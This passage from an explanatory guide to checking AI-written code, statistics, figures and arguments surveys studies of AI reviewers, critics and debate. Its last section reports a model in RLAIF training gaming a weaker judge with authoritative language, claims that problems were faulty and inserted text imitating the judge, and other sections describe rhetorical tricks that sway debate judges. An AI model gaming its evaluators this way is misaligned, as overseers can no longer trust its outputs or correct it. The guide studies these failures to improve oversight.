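The last column assumes that 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, which is the share of passing Django patches that the stronger tests reject. Without a reviewer, 83.3% of the patches would be correct, so the best setting adds about eight percentage points. In 100 patches, Opus at high effort would stop about 9 of the 17 wrong ones, along with 5 correct ones.

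All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at higher effort, though the evidence for Sonnet was weaker. Opus improved almost entirely between low and medium effort, while Sonnet improved more between medium and high. At medium effort, Haiku caught eight more wrong patches than at low effort but also rejected five more correct ones. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 of the 90 patches without reasoning first, and 6 of those were wrong.

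The reviewers' comments were more useful than their verdicts alone. Across all nine settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those cases the review described the defect that made the patch wrong. A team that reads only the verdicts would miss these warnings.

Running the same model again is unlikely to help much. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time. Combining models looks more promising. Opus at medium effort stopped 29 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort stopped 27, with 22 in common, so rejecting every patch that either model rejected would have stopped 34. It would also have rejected more correct patches than Opus did alone.

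Opus also seemed to remember many of the official fixes from its training. Given only a problem's description, it reproduced about two-thirds of the lines in the fix that it could not have copied from the description. Yet at high effort it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it fully remembered the fix, compared with 31% when it remembered only part of it. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the problems with fully remembered fixes may also have been harder to review.

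### How wrong the wrong patches were

The 55 "wrong" patches may not all have been wrong, which is the main doubt about these results. Shen and colleagues had an AI model compare each failed test with the original description of the problem. In its assessment, 32 of the patches failed on behaviour that the description didn't require, and only six failed on behaviour that the description clearly required. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 but only one of the six.

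Without those 32 patches, Opus accepted 13 of the remaining 23 at low effort and 8 (35%) at high effort, so the true rate of false acceptance may be well below 45%. The assumption that 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong may be too high for the same reason. With the 32 patches removed, high effort has no statistically significant benefit for any of the models, partly because so few patches are left. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewers, made these judgements, and no person checked them.

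The lead author develops Trust My Bot, a product that has an AI system review code before accepting it, and another author also works on it. Claude Opus 5.5 also ran the analysis and drafted the paper. However, the team registered its plan for the Opus reviews in advance and published the data. It also concluded that no setting is a strong safeguard, which doesn't help sell AI review. All the patches came from one well-known project, so the rates could be quite different for a company's private code.

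### Rules that the code doesn't reveal

Some bugs break a rule that doesn't appear in the code. Zietsman (2026) tested whether AI reviewers find such bugs by planting one in each of several short functions and having models review each function five times.

In every run of the first experiment, Claude found all five textbook bugs, including a faulty leap-year rule. The second experiment used conventions from fields such as insurance and finance. At first, comments in the functions stated the correct convention, so Claude only had to compare the comment with the code. Zietsman replaced the comments with neutral ones and reran the test. Claude then found three of the bugs every time and another in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimated interest rates between two dates along a straight line, where bond markets use a logarithmic method. In all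 five runs, Claude raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

The third experiment used four reviewers and five other rules.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel that an aircraft must keep in reserve | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When the "gas day" starts in the energy trade | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
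| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| How to calculate a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Claude stated these figures as the official rule in all five runs. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug every time until Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it.

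These experiments are small. Each figure comes from one function, and five reviews of the same function are far from independent. Zietsman also chose the bugs to test his argument that AI reviewers need a written specification. He wrote tests based on each rule, and they caught every bug, but he already knew which bugs they had to catch.

Newer models can probably check code against more of these rules, but not against one that a company has never published, such as the manager's threshold. A reviewer who sees only `mismatch_score > 3` has no reason to object to it, but the mistake is easy to spot when the sentence "at or above 3" is beside it. The comments in Zietsman's second experiment revealed the answers in the same way. The easiest way to improve an AI code review may be to give the reviewer the requirement along with the code.

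### Is AI-written code harder for people to review?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, last revised in May 2026, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis argues that programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves have to understand it first, or the change won't work. They can accept an AI-written change that passes its tests without understanding it, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. He adds that human mistakes take many forms, and another person can often notice them by thinking differently, while a language model's code looks plausible even when it is wrong.

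Programmers find some AI-written errors hard to see. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an *assertion*, a line of code stating what must be true of the result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing, and were equally confident about both kinds.

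One of the functions returned the items common to two lists, each listed once. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but failed if an item appeared twice in the first list. Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. People judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did.

All the assertions were AI-written, so this doesn't show that they were harder to judge than human ones would have been. Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained with RLHF fits Spinellis's argument better, although that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also offers some support, since it finds that AI-written code is often compact and regular, and advises reviewers not to look only for excessive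 complexity.

By contrast, the 34 software practitioners and researchers in a survey cited by Gao and colleagues considered most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which are much like the mistakes people make.

Two other experiments tested whether developers review code differently when they believe AI was involved. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners reviewed code while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written, up to 60% longer for complex code, but their eye movements did not suggest a more thorough reading. People had written all of the code, even the passages labelled as AI-written, and the study did not measure how many bugs the participants found.

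In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated four pieces of code. They rated the same code higher when told that its author was a senior engineer, but being told that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. The study didn't count the bugs they found, but some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one comment.

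To test Spinellis's claim directly, researchers would have to give developers human-written and AI-written programs with comparable bugs and count how many bugs the developers find in each. None of these experiments did that. Spinellis seems right that passing tests removes the pressure to understand the code, but it is still uncertain whether AI-written code is itself harder to review.

### How much checking developers do

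The surveys suggest that many developers do little checking. Only a quarter of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported accepting such code less often (correlation −0.53), though the data are self-reported.

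Scientists seem to check code mainly by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of a task they had done with AI. Over half mentioned running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or a review by another person. The manager's script would have passed this check, since it runs without an error message.

Review in open-source projects may be improving. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had asked the AI for them. That developer knows best what the code was meant to do, but is likely to overlook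 anything missing from the original request.

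## Checking numbers, tables and figures

A reader who can't run the code behind a report can still check whether its numbers are consistent. Some of these checks take seconds and need only the document, while others need the original data. It makes sense to do the quick checks on every number and save the rest for the numbers the conclusions depend on.

### Totals and repeated numbers

The rows of a table should add up to its total, and the shares of a whole should add up to 100%. Rounding can cause small gaps. For example, three equal shares, each printed as 33%, add up to 99%. If a survey allows several answers, the percentages can add up to far more than 100%. An overall average must lie between the lowest and highest group averages. Reviewers should also check how the text describes changes. A drop in the error rate from 5% to 4% is a drop of one percentage point, or 20%, not 1%.

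A slightly slower check is to find every place where the same quantity appears. Someone who corrects a table may forget to update the abstract, so reviewers can search the whole document for each number in the abstract. Two numbers can differ for a good reason, for example because one covers everyone who joined a study and the other only those who finished it. Agreement is weak evidence that a number is right, because the office manager's 3,729 records could be wrong in the abstract, a table and the conclusion alike.

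AI reviewers are fairly good at finding wrong numbers, and running code made Claude Code better at it in astrophysics papers.

### Whether a mean is possible

The mean rating of 3.48 in the manager's trial plan fails a test called *GRIM* (granularity-related inconsistency of means). The 20 clerks gave whole-number ratings, so the total must also be a whole number, but a mean of 3.48 would need a total of 69.6. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50.

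The test works best on small samples. With 20 ratings, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so a mean with random decimals has an 80% chance of failing. With 50 ratings the chance is 50%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect errors. The same arithmetic works for percentages, and a reader could use it to tell that 18.1% of 200 patients was impossible in the heart study described earlier. *GRIM*, the guide to scrutiny, a free package for the statistics language R, covers both means and percentages.

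In *The GRIM Test* (2017), Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised the test, examined 260 psychology articles. Only 71 had results they could test. Of those, 36 contained at least one mean that looked impossible, and 16 contained several. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. That is a good record for such a simple test, although the odd means in the other 12 articles may have had different causes.

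The test gives false alarms when its assumptions don't hold. As *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) explains, the data must be whole numbers and the reviewer must know the sample size. If 21 clerks had answered, a total of 73 would give 3.476, which rounds to 3.48. If each of the 20 clerks had answered two questions and the mean covered both, there would be 40 ratings, and a total of 139 would give 3.475, which rounds to 3.47 or 3.48 depending on the rounding rule. A reviewer should ask how many people answered and how many questions the mean covers before calling it wrong.

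### Whether a p-value fits its test

Researchers often report a p-value along with a test statistic, which summarises how strongly the data point to a difference. Anyone can calculate the p-value from the statistic and, for some tests, the *degrees of freedom*, a number that depends mainly on the sample size.

Suppose the manager runs the trial and reports that the tool reduced errors, with z = 1.88 and p = 0.03. That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only evidence of improvement, but the plan called for a two-sided test. The two-sided p-value is 0.06, which is above the 0.05 threshold, so the result isn't significant.

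The program *statcheck* automates this check. It converts an article to plain text, finds results in the standard format of psychology journals, recalculates each p-value and flags any reported value that doesn't match. It also allows for rounding. For example, it accepts a reported "p < .05" for a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = 0.055, but the unrounded statistic could be as high as 2.05, which gives p = 0.0498.

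Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 258,105 results from 16,695 articles. In 49.6% of the articles, at least one p-value didn't match its reported test statistic and degrees of freedom. In 12.9%, at least one mismatch was large enough to change whether a result was significant. Only 1.4% of individual p-values had an error that serious, but the rate per article is higher because articles contain many p-values.

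These serious mismatches were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Authors may be less inclined to recheck a result they hoped for, or journals may be more likely to publish it. A flagged p-value may still be correct, because a misplaced decimal point in the test statistic triggers the same flag.

Nuijten and colleagues tested statcheck against an earlier manual check of 49 articles. It read only 67.5% of the results, mainly because it misses tables and any result with an extra number in the middle. Of the 56 p-values it flagged, 11 were false alarms because it didn't recognise corrections for multiple tests, which raise p-values on purpose. Another 11 were harmless cases of p-values printed as ".000", which is strictly impossible but usually means "below .001".

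Statcheck can also miss a real error. If an article contains the phrase "one-sided" anywhere, statcheck accepts any p-value that would be correct for a one-sided test, so it would accept the manager's 0.03. A reviewer can have a language model extract results from tables and unusual formats, then use ordinary software to recalculate them.

### Recomputing from the data

GRIM can show that 3.48 is wrong, but the reviewer needs the ratings to find the correct mean. Suppose one clerk gave a 1, two gave a 2, six gave a 3, eight gave a 4 and three gave a 5. The 20 ratings total 70, so the mean is 3.50.

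For a larger study, the reviewer starts with the raw file, applies the exclusions described in the text and recalculates every important number. If the results differ from the printed ones, the cause may be an unreported step, such as dropping incomplete records. Recalculating takes longer than any of the other checks, but it catches errors that leave the printed numbers consistent with each other.

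If an AI system wrote the report, the reviewer can ask for a script that reads the data and fills in the tables. Then nobody has to retype a number, and a second person can rerun the script. The script still needs checking like any other code, and rerunning it can't show that the data are real or that the people who recorded them understood the question.

### Comparing a chart with its table

A reviewer can check most charts by reading off the highest, lowest and last values and comparing them with the table. The units and the direction of the trend should match too. *FMMD* (2026), a collection of open peer reviews, lists other mismatches to look for between figures and text. The text may describe something the figure doesn't show, give a different sample size, or cite the figure for a conclusion it doesn't support.

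A chart can also mislead even when every value in it is correct. The faults below come from *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) and *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

| Fault | Effect | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bars that don't start at zero | Small differences look large | The lowest number on the axis |
| Upside-down axis | A rise looks like a fall | Which end has the higher values |
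| Two vertical axes | Unrelated lines seem to move together | Each line against its own axis |
| Uneven steps, such as 10, 20, 40, 45 | Slopes change without a reason | The gaps between the numbers |
| Bubbles scaled by radius | A doubled value gets four times the area | Two bubbles against the table |
| A line joining separate categories | Unrelated groups look like a trend | Whether the order of the points means anything |

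If the manager draws the error rates of 5% and 4% as bars on an axis that starts at 3.5%, one bar will be three times as tall as the other, although the higher rate is only a quarter larger. The rule about zero applies to bars because readers compare their lengths. Line charts don't need to start at zero, and doing so can make important changes hard to see, such as a fever on a chart of body temperature.

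Redrawing the chart from the data with default settings exposes most of these faults at once. If the new chart gives a different impression, the reviewer can look for the design choice that caused the difference.

### Measurement or illustration?

An image generator can produce a convincing microscope photograph or a smooth curve of "typical results" with no data behind it. *M2-Verify* (2026), a test of whether models can check claims against scientific figures, warns that authors who use AI to make or improve figures may end up relying on invented details. The PNAS commentary with the fake references also contained an AI-generated figure.

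For every image, the reviewer should ask what produced it. A photograph should have an original file from a camera or instrument, and a plot should have a table of numbers and a script. A diagram of how a trial works needs neither, as long as readers can tell it is a diagram. An image that looks like a measurement shouldn't count as evidence if nobody can supply its source.

### What two older models did with figures

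*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, an August 2026 audit by Emad Alharbi, tested how well AI reviewers make these comparisons. Alharbi took 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, and planted 145 errors in 55 of them. A careful reader could have found every error using evidence left in the same paper.

The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, open-weight models (anyone can download them) that were well behind the best models of the time. With an ordinary request for a review, they found 12.1% of the errors and none of those that reversed a trend. A short instruction to cross-check numbers and figures raised the overall share to 22.2%.

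Giving the models the figures made their reviews worse. With the ordinary request, Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%. Both also gave the unaltered papers higher scores with the figures, by up to 0.9 points out of ten. When told to cross-check, Pixtral found 25% of the errors with or without the figures, so the drop in detection isn't inevitable. Nine of the planted errors contradicted only a figure, and neither model reliably found any of them.

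Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models had not received, even though the review form told them to write "not assessable" in that case. A reader would assume that the reviewer had looked at the figures. A person can check whether it did by asking for a detail that appears only in the image, such as the colour of a line.

### Newer models and real contradictions

Better models have the same problem, at least when they have to find the faulty figure themselves. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 31 complete papers. In each paper, a human referee had found a real contradiction between the text and a figure or table. For example, one caption said that a system received text, but the diagram showed it receiving a photograph.

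The models mentioned the faulty figure in 60.6% of 1,445 reviews but identified the contradiction in only 3.3%. They mentioned the nearest sound figure almost as often as the faulty one, so a comment about a figure is poor evidence that the model checked it. The true detection rate may be even lower than 3.3%, because two of the researchers both agreed with the AI graders on only ten of the 19 accepted reviews that they could judge.

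The set included only contradictions that referees had caught, and nobody knows how many others they missed, so these numbers don't show that people are better at finding contradictions.

In a separate run, telling the model which figure to check, without saying that anything was wrong with it, raised detection from 4.3% to 20.4%. A general instruction to look for contradictions didn't help much, though it did in Alharbi's audit, perhaps because most of the errors there were in the text. Letting the model choose which figures to check didn't help either, because its top three choices included the faulty one only 34% of the time. A reviewer who uses AI to check figures should therefore give the model one figure at a time, with the sentences that refer to it. This will still miss many errors, and it may produce more false alarms.

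### How well models see

The strongest current models read images much better than those did, but they still make most of their simple mistakes on images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November study by Google researchers, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The models often misjudged positions or miscounted objects, and more than half of the counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element.

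Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answers every question in a group of four similar ones correctly on all four tries. For vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra did this 90.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did it 62.4% of the time. More reasoning can fix a slip in a calculation, but it helped little with vision questions. It raised the average score by only 5 points on charts, compared with 28.5 points on questions about following strict instructions.

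The 73% figure depends partly on the choice of questions. More than half included an image, only 28 were about charts, and earlier models had failed at least some of their attempts at each one. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't enlarge part of an image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a different test with 24 models, perception accounted for 53% of the failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is harder, and the best score for recognising text in its images was 45.3%, even with GPT-6 Astra among the models tested.

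Better visual perception alone may not make a model good at checking figures. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 reviews that the graders accepted as identifying the contradiction. But its accuracy on Humanity's First Exam was only 60.0%, compared with 83.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did much worse at finding contradictions. The two tests differ in many ways, but it seems a model can read a figure well and still not compare it with the text.

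The human volunteers in the study by Kelly and colleagues did best on vision questions and worst on mathematics and algorithms, roughly the opposite of the models. That is a reason to have people check the figures and leave more of the arithmetic to software. But people miss things in figures too, as the readers of the heart study did.

### Charts that mislead

A misleading chart is harder to catch than one with wrong values, because its values still match the table. *MisVisFix* (2025) cites experiments in which truncated axes changed how people interpreted data, though these results don't show how often people notice the truncation.

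*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on 140 tasks that involved reading a chart on a web page and then submitting a decision, such as which region should get priority. Each task had two versions that differed only in the chart. The agents chose correctly 77.4% of the time with the clean chart and 43.2% with the misleading one. Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful with misleading charts, fell from 85.0% to 54.3%. When an agent succeeded with the clean chart but failed with the misleading one, it picked the answer the distortion suggested 89% of the time.

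The researchers chose these charts because they are misleading, so ordinary charts should cause far fewer errors. *ChartAttack* (2026) tested 19 models on questions about charts and found a smaller effect, with misleading designs lowering accuracy by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

Warnings help AI systems about as little as they help people. When Li and colleagues added a general warning to the instructions of six agents, their success rate on misleading charts rose only from 40.8% to 45.6%.

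Mahbub and colleagues had more success by changing the procedure. Their system first extracts structured information from the chart, then uses it to answer the question. This reduced the effect of misleading designs on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76% without any warning to the model, though it didn't help every model. A reviewer can do something similar by asking the model to write down the axis ranges and values before it interprets the chart. If the data are available, giving the model the table is better still, since it can then calculate the trend without reading the chart.

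## Reviewing work beyond the reviewer's own ability

The office manager can't derive a sample-size formula, but can tell that the plan's formula is wrong once a simulation shows a power of 55%. Reviewing is much harder when no such test exists and the reviewer can't follow the work, such as when a model that knows more pharmacology than the reviewer writes a long argument that a drug is safe.

Training a model on its overseers' approval makes its work even harder to review, because it mainly removes the errors they notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and its overseers notice 80. If training removes nine-tenths of those 80 and none of the others, 8 visible errors and 20 hidden ones remain. The overseers now catch only 29% of the errors, down from 80%. They have also seen the errors drop from 80 to 8, so they will think the model is ten times as reliable as before, although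 its total errors have fallen only from 100 to 28.

In real training, learning to avoid visible errors often helps with hidden ones too. But stronger models' errors seem harder to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports that people found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest model's summaries and in less than 70% of the strongest model's. Some of that difference is real improvement, but some may be flaws that people no longer noticed, and the counts don't show how much is due to each.

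### Four questions about a review method

A method that works on today's outputs may fail on those of a stronger model. These questions help to predict whether it will.

| Question | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does checking cost less than producing? | Give the reviewer a fraction of the time or computing power the author used | Detection drops sharply |
| Does the verdict depend on persuasion? | Keep the content and change the style | The verdict changes |
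| Do reviewer and author share blind spots? | Compare which planted errors different reviewers miss | They miss the same ones |
| What does the method leave unchecked? | Ask the reviewer to name the error as well as reject the work | Right verdicts for wrong reasons |

Checking a program often takes less work than writing it, because one failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, while writing a correct one can take a long search. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured this in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* by giving an AI code reviewer different amounts of computing power. Even with a small fraction of the computing power used by the model that wrote the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed. As its computing power was reduced, however, its detection rate fell faster on AI-written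 code than on human-written code. The test also couldn't count problems that nobody had found before.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that models were better at judging answers than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but judging 76% to 91% of answers correctly. The comparison favors judging, because a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck, while guessing almost never produces a working program.

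Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct, and the best was right 89.55% of the time. A majority vote of three judges with that accuracy would be right about 97% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the best real panel of three reached 89.61%. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that when AI judges had to pick the best of several proofs, averaging the scores of different judges rarely beat using the best single judge.

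Pooling models worked much better on the papers with planted errors, where it raised detection by about 12 points in one test and 22 in another. This is probably because an error counted as detected in those tests if any model mentioned it, whereas a majority vote discards errors that only one judge notices. So someone with several AI reviewers should read all their objections, not just count their votes.

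### Whether the reviewer found the actual error

Most tests of oversight methods record only whether the verdict was right. But a judge can reject bad work for the wrong reason, as GPT-5.5 did with some proofs, and that success may not carry over to harder work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban. For each solution, experts either confirmed that it was correct or described its errors.

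Eight models released between late 2024 and mid-2025 judged the solutions and tried to identify the errors. The table shows how often the best model identified the error correctly.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |
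| Sentences about Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Sentences about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |

The medical comparison shows a large difference, but the human figure comes from a single clinician, and a panel would probably have done better. A Claude model also checked whether each explanation matched the expert's, and experts often disagreed about what was wrong.

The third row matters most for oversight. Both people and models did badly when a faulty argument ended in a true conclusion, and a review that checks only the conclusion would pass every such argument. Recognizing that a solution was flawed also didn't guarantee identifying the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at separating sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaw.

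### AI critics that point to a flaw

An AI critic reads an answer and lists specific problems, usually quoting the passage where each one occurs. A person then checks each problem, drops the false ones, adds any others they find and decides what to do. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, as was the case with the `> 3` in the manager's script.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether AI-written criticisms help readers find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. For some of the summaries, human writers had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. Readers who saw eight AI-written criticisms found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help. Readers with help were only slightly less accurate, with 71% of their criticisms valid, compared with 73% for readers without it.

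In the same experiments, the models could often identify a bad answer without producing a criticism that explained why it was bad, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. This limits how much they help a reviewer, who can't do much with a bare statement that something is wrong.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a critic, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described the bugs and ranked criticisms of the altered code. The team then used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write the kind of criticism the contractors preferred.

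CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the AI criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more trivial and nonexistent bugs than people did.

People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT alone. They also reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone. People therefore contributed mostly by removing false complaints, which works only while they can recognise them.

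McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". People who checked the problems it reported judged that 24% of those answers deserved a substantially lower rating. A second rater working without criticisms marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's value, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged.

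By October 2025, a later OpenAI reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. It could read the whole project and run the code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding system, the figure was 46%. These rates measure accuracy only roughly, since people sometimes follow bad advice and ignore good advice.

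The team deliberately accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop reading a reviewer that wastes their time. Their rule for whether a comment is worth making is

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 5, and fixing the bug would save an hour. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 24 minutes on average, while one with a 15% chance loses about 5. If fixing the bug would save ten hours, the 15% comment saves about 76 minutes on average. A reviewer tuned for everyday programming will therefore omit comments that would be worth making on code for a medical device, and the absence of a comment is weaker evidence that the code is right.

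### Debate before a weaker judge

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each model can win by exposing the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the judge is in roughly the same position as anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. In earlier experiments with people, judges often made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

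In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and consultancy on claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

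The improvement is probably real (p = 0.028), but 57.6% is not far above guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, too few to rule out a true rate of 50%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0, so chance could easily explain it.

Most of the AI judges had no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%, the best human result, while no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

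Elasky and colleagues try to explain why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees, with reasons. They tested five pairs of models and scored the judge on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

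In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failed pairs, the judge was gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model. Among the correct verdicts examined, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it usually summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation fits how people respond to confident advice.

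Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of rebuttal changed almost no verdicts, so anyone reviewing a single piece of work can ask for one independent criticism and skip the debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a more cooperative method, in which the two models work through their disagreement step by step. It beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but did slightly worse with stronger ones.

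### When the better speaker wins

Debate could fail if judges reward rhetorical technique. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using AI debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or *anchoring*, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first thing they hear. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit.

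The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. All four types of trick had an effect in this direction, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge and moved none in the other direction, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The longer arguments also included an additional reason, which a judge might reasonably give some weight. Still, 8.6 points is about half the gain that Carro's human judges got from debate, and training a model to win debates would reward it for finding better tricks.

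### AI verdicts as a training signal

*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) trains a model on the verdicts of an AI judge, which may well be older and weaker than the model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the effects of using a weaker judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge, and used the answer key only to measure the results.

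Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems faulty and inserted text written to look as if it came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such text. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its approval rose while the share of correct answers fell.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play the critic as well. If six of eight judge votes accepted a solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the small gain of two points because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

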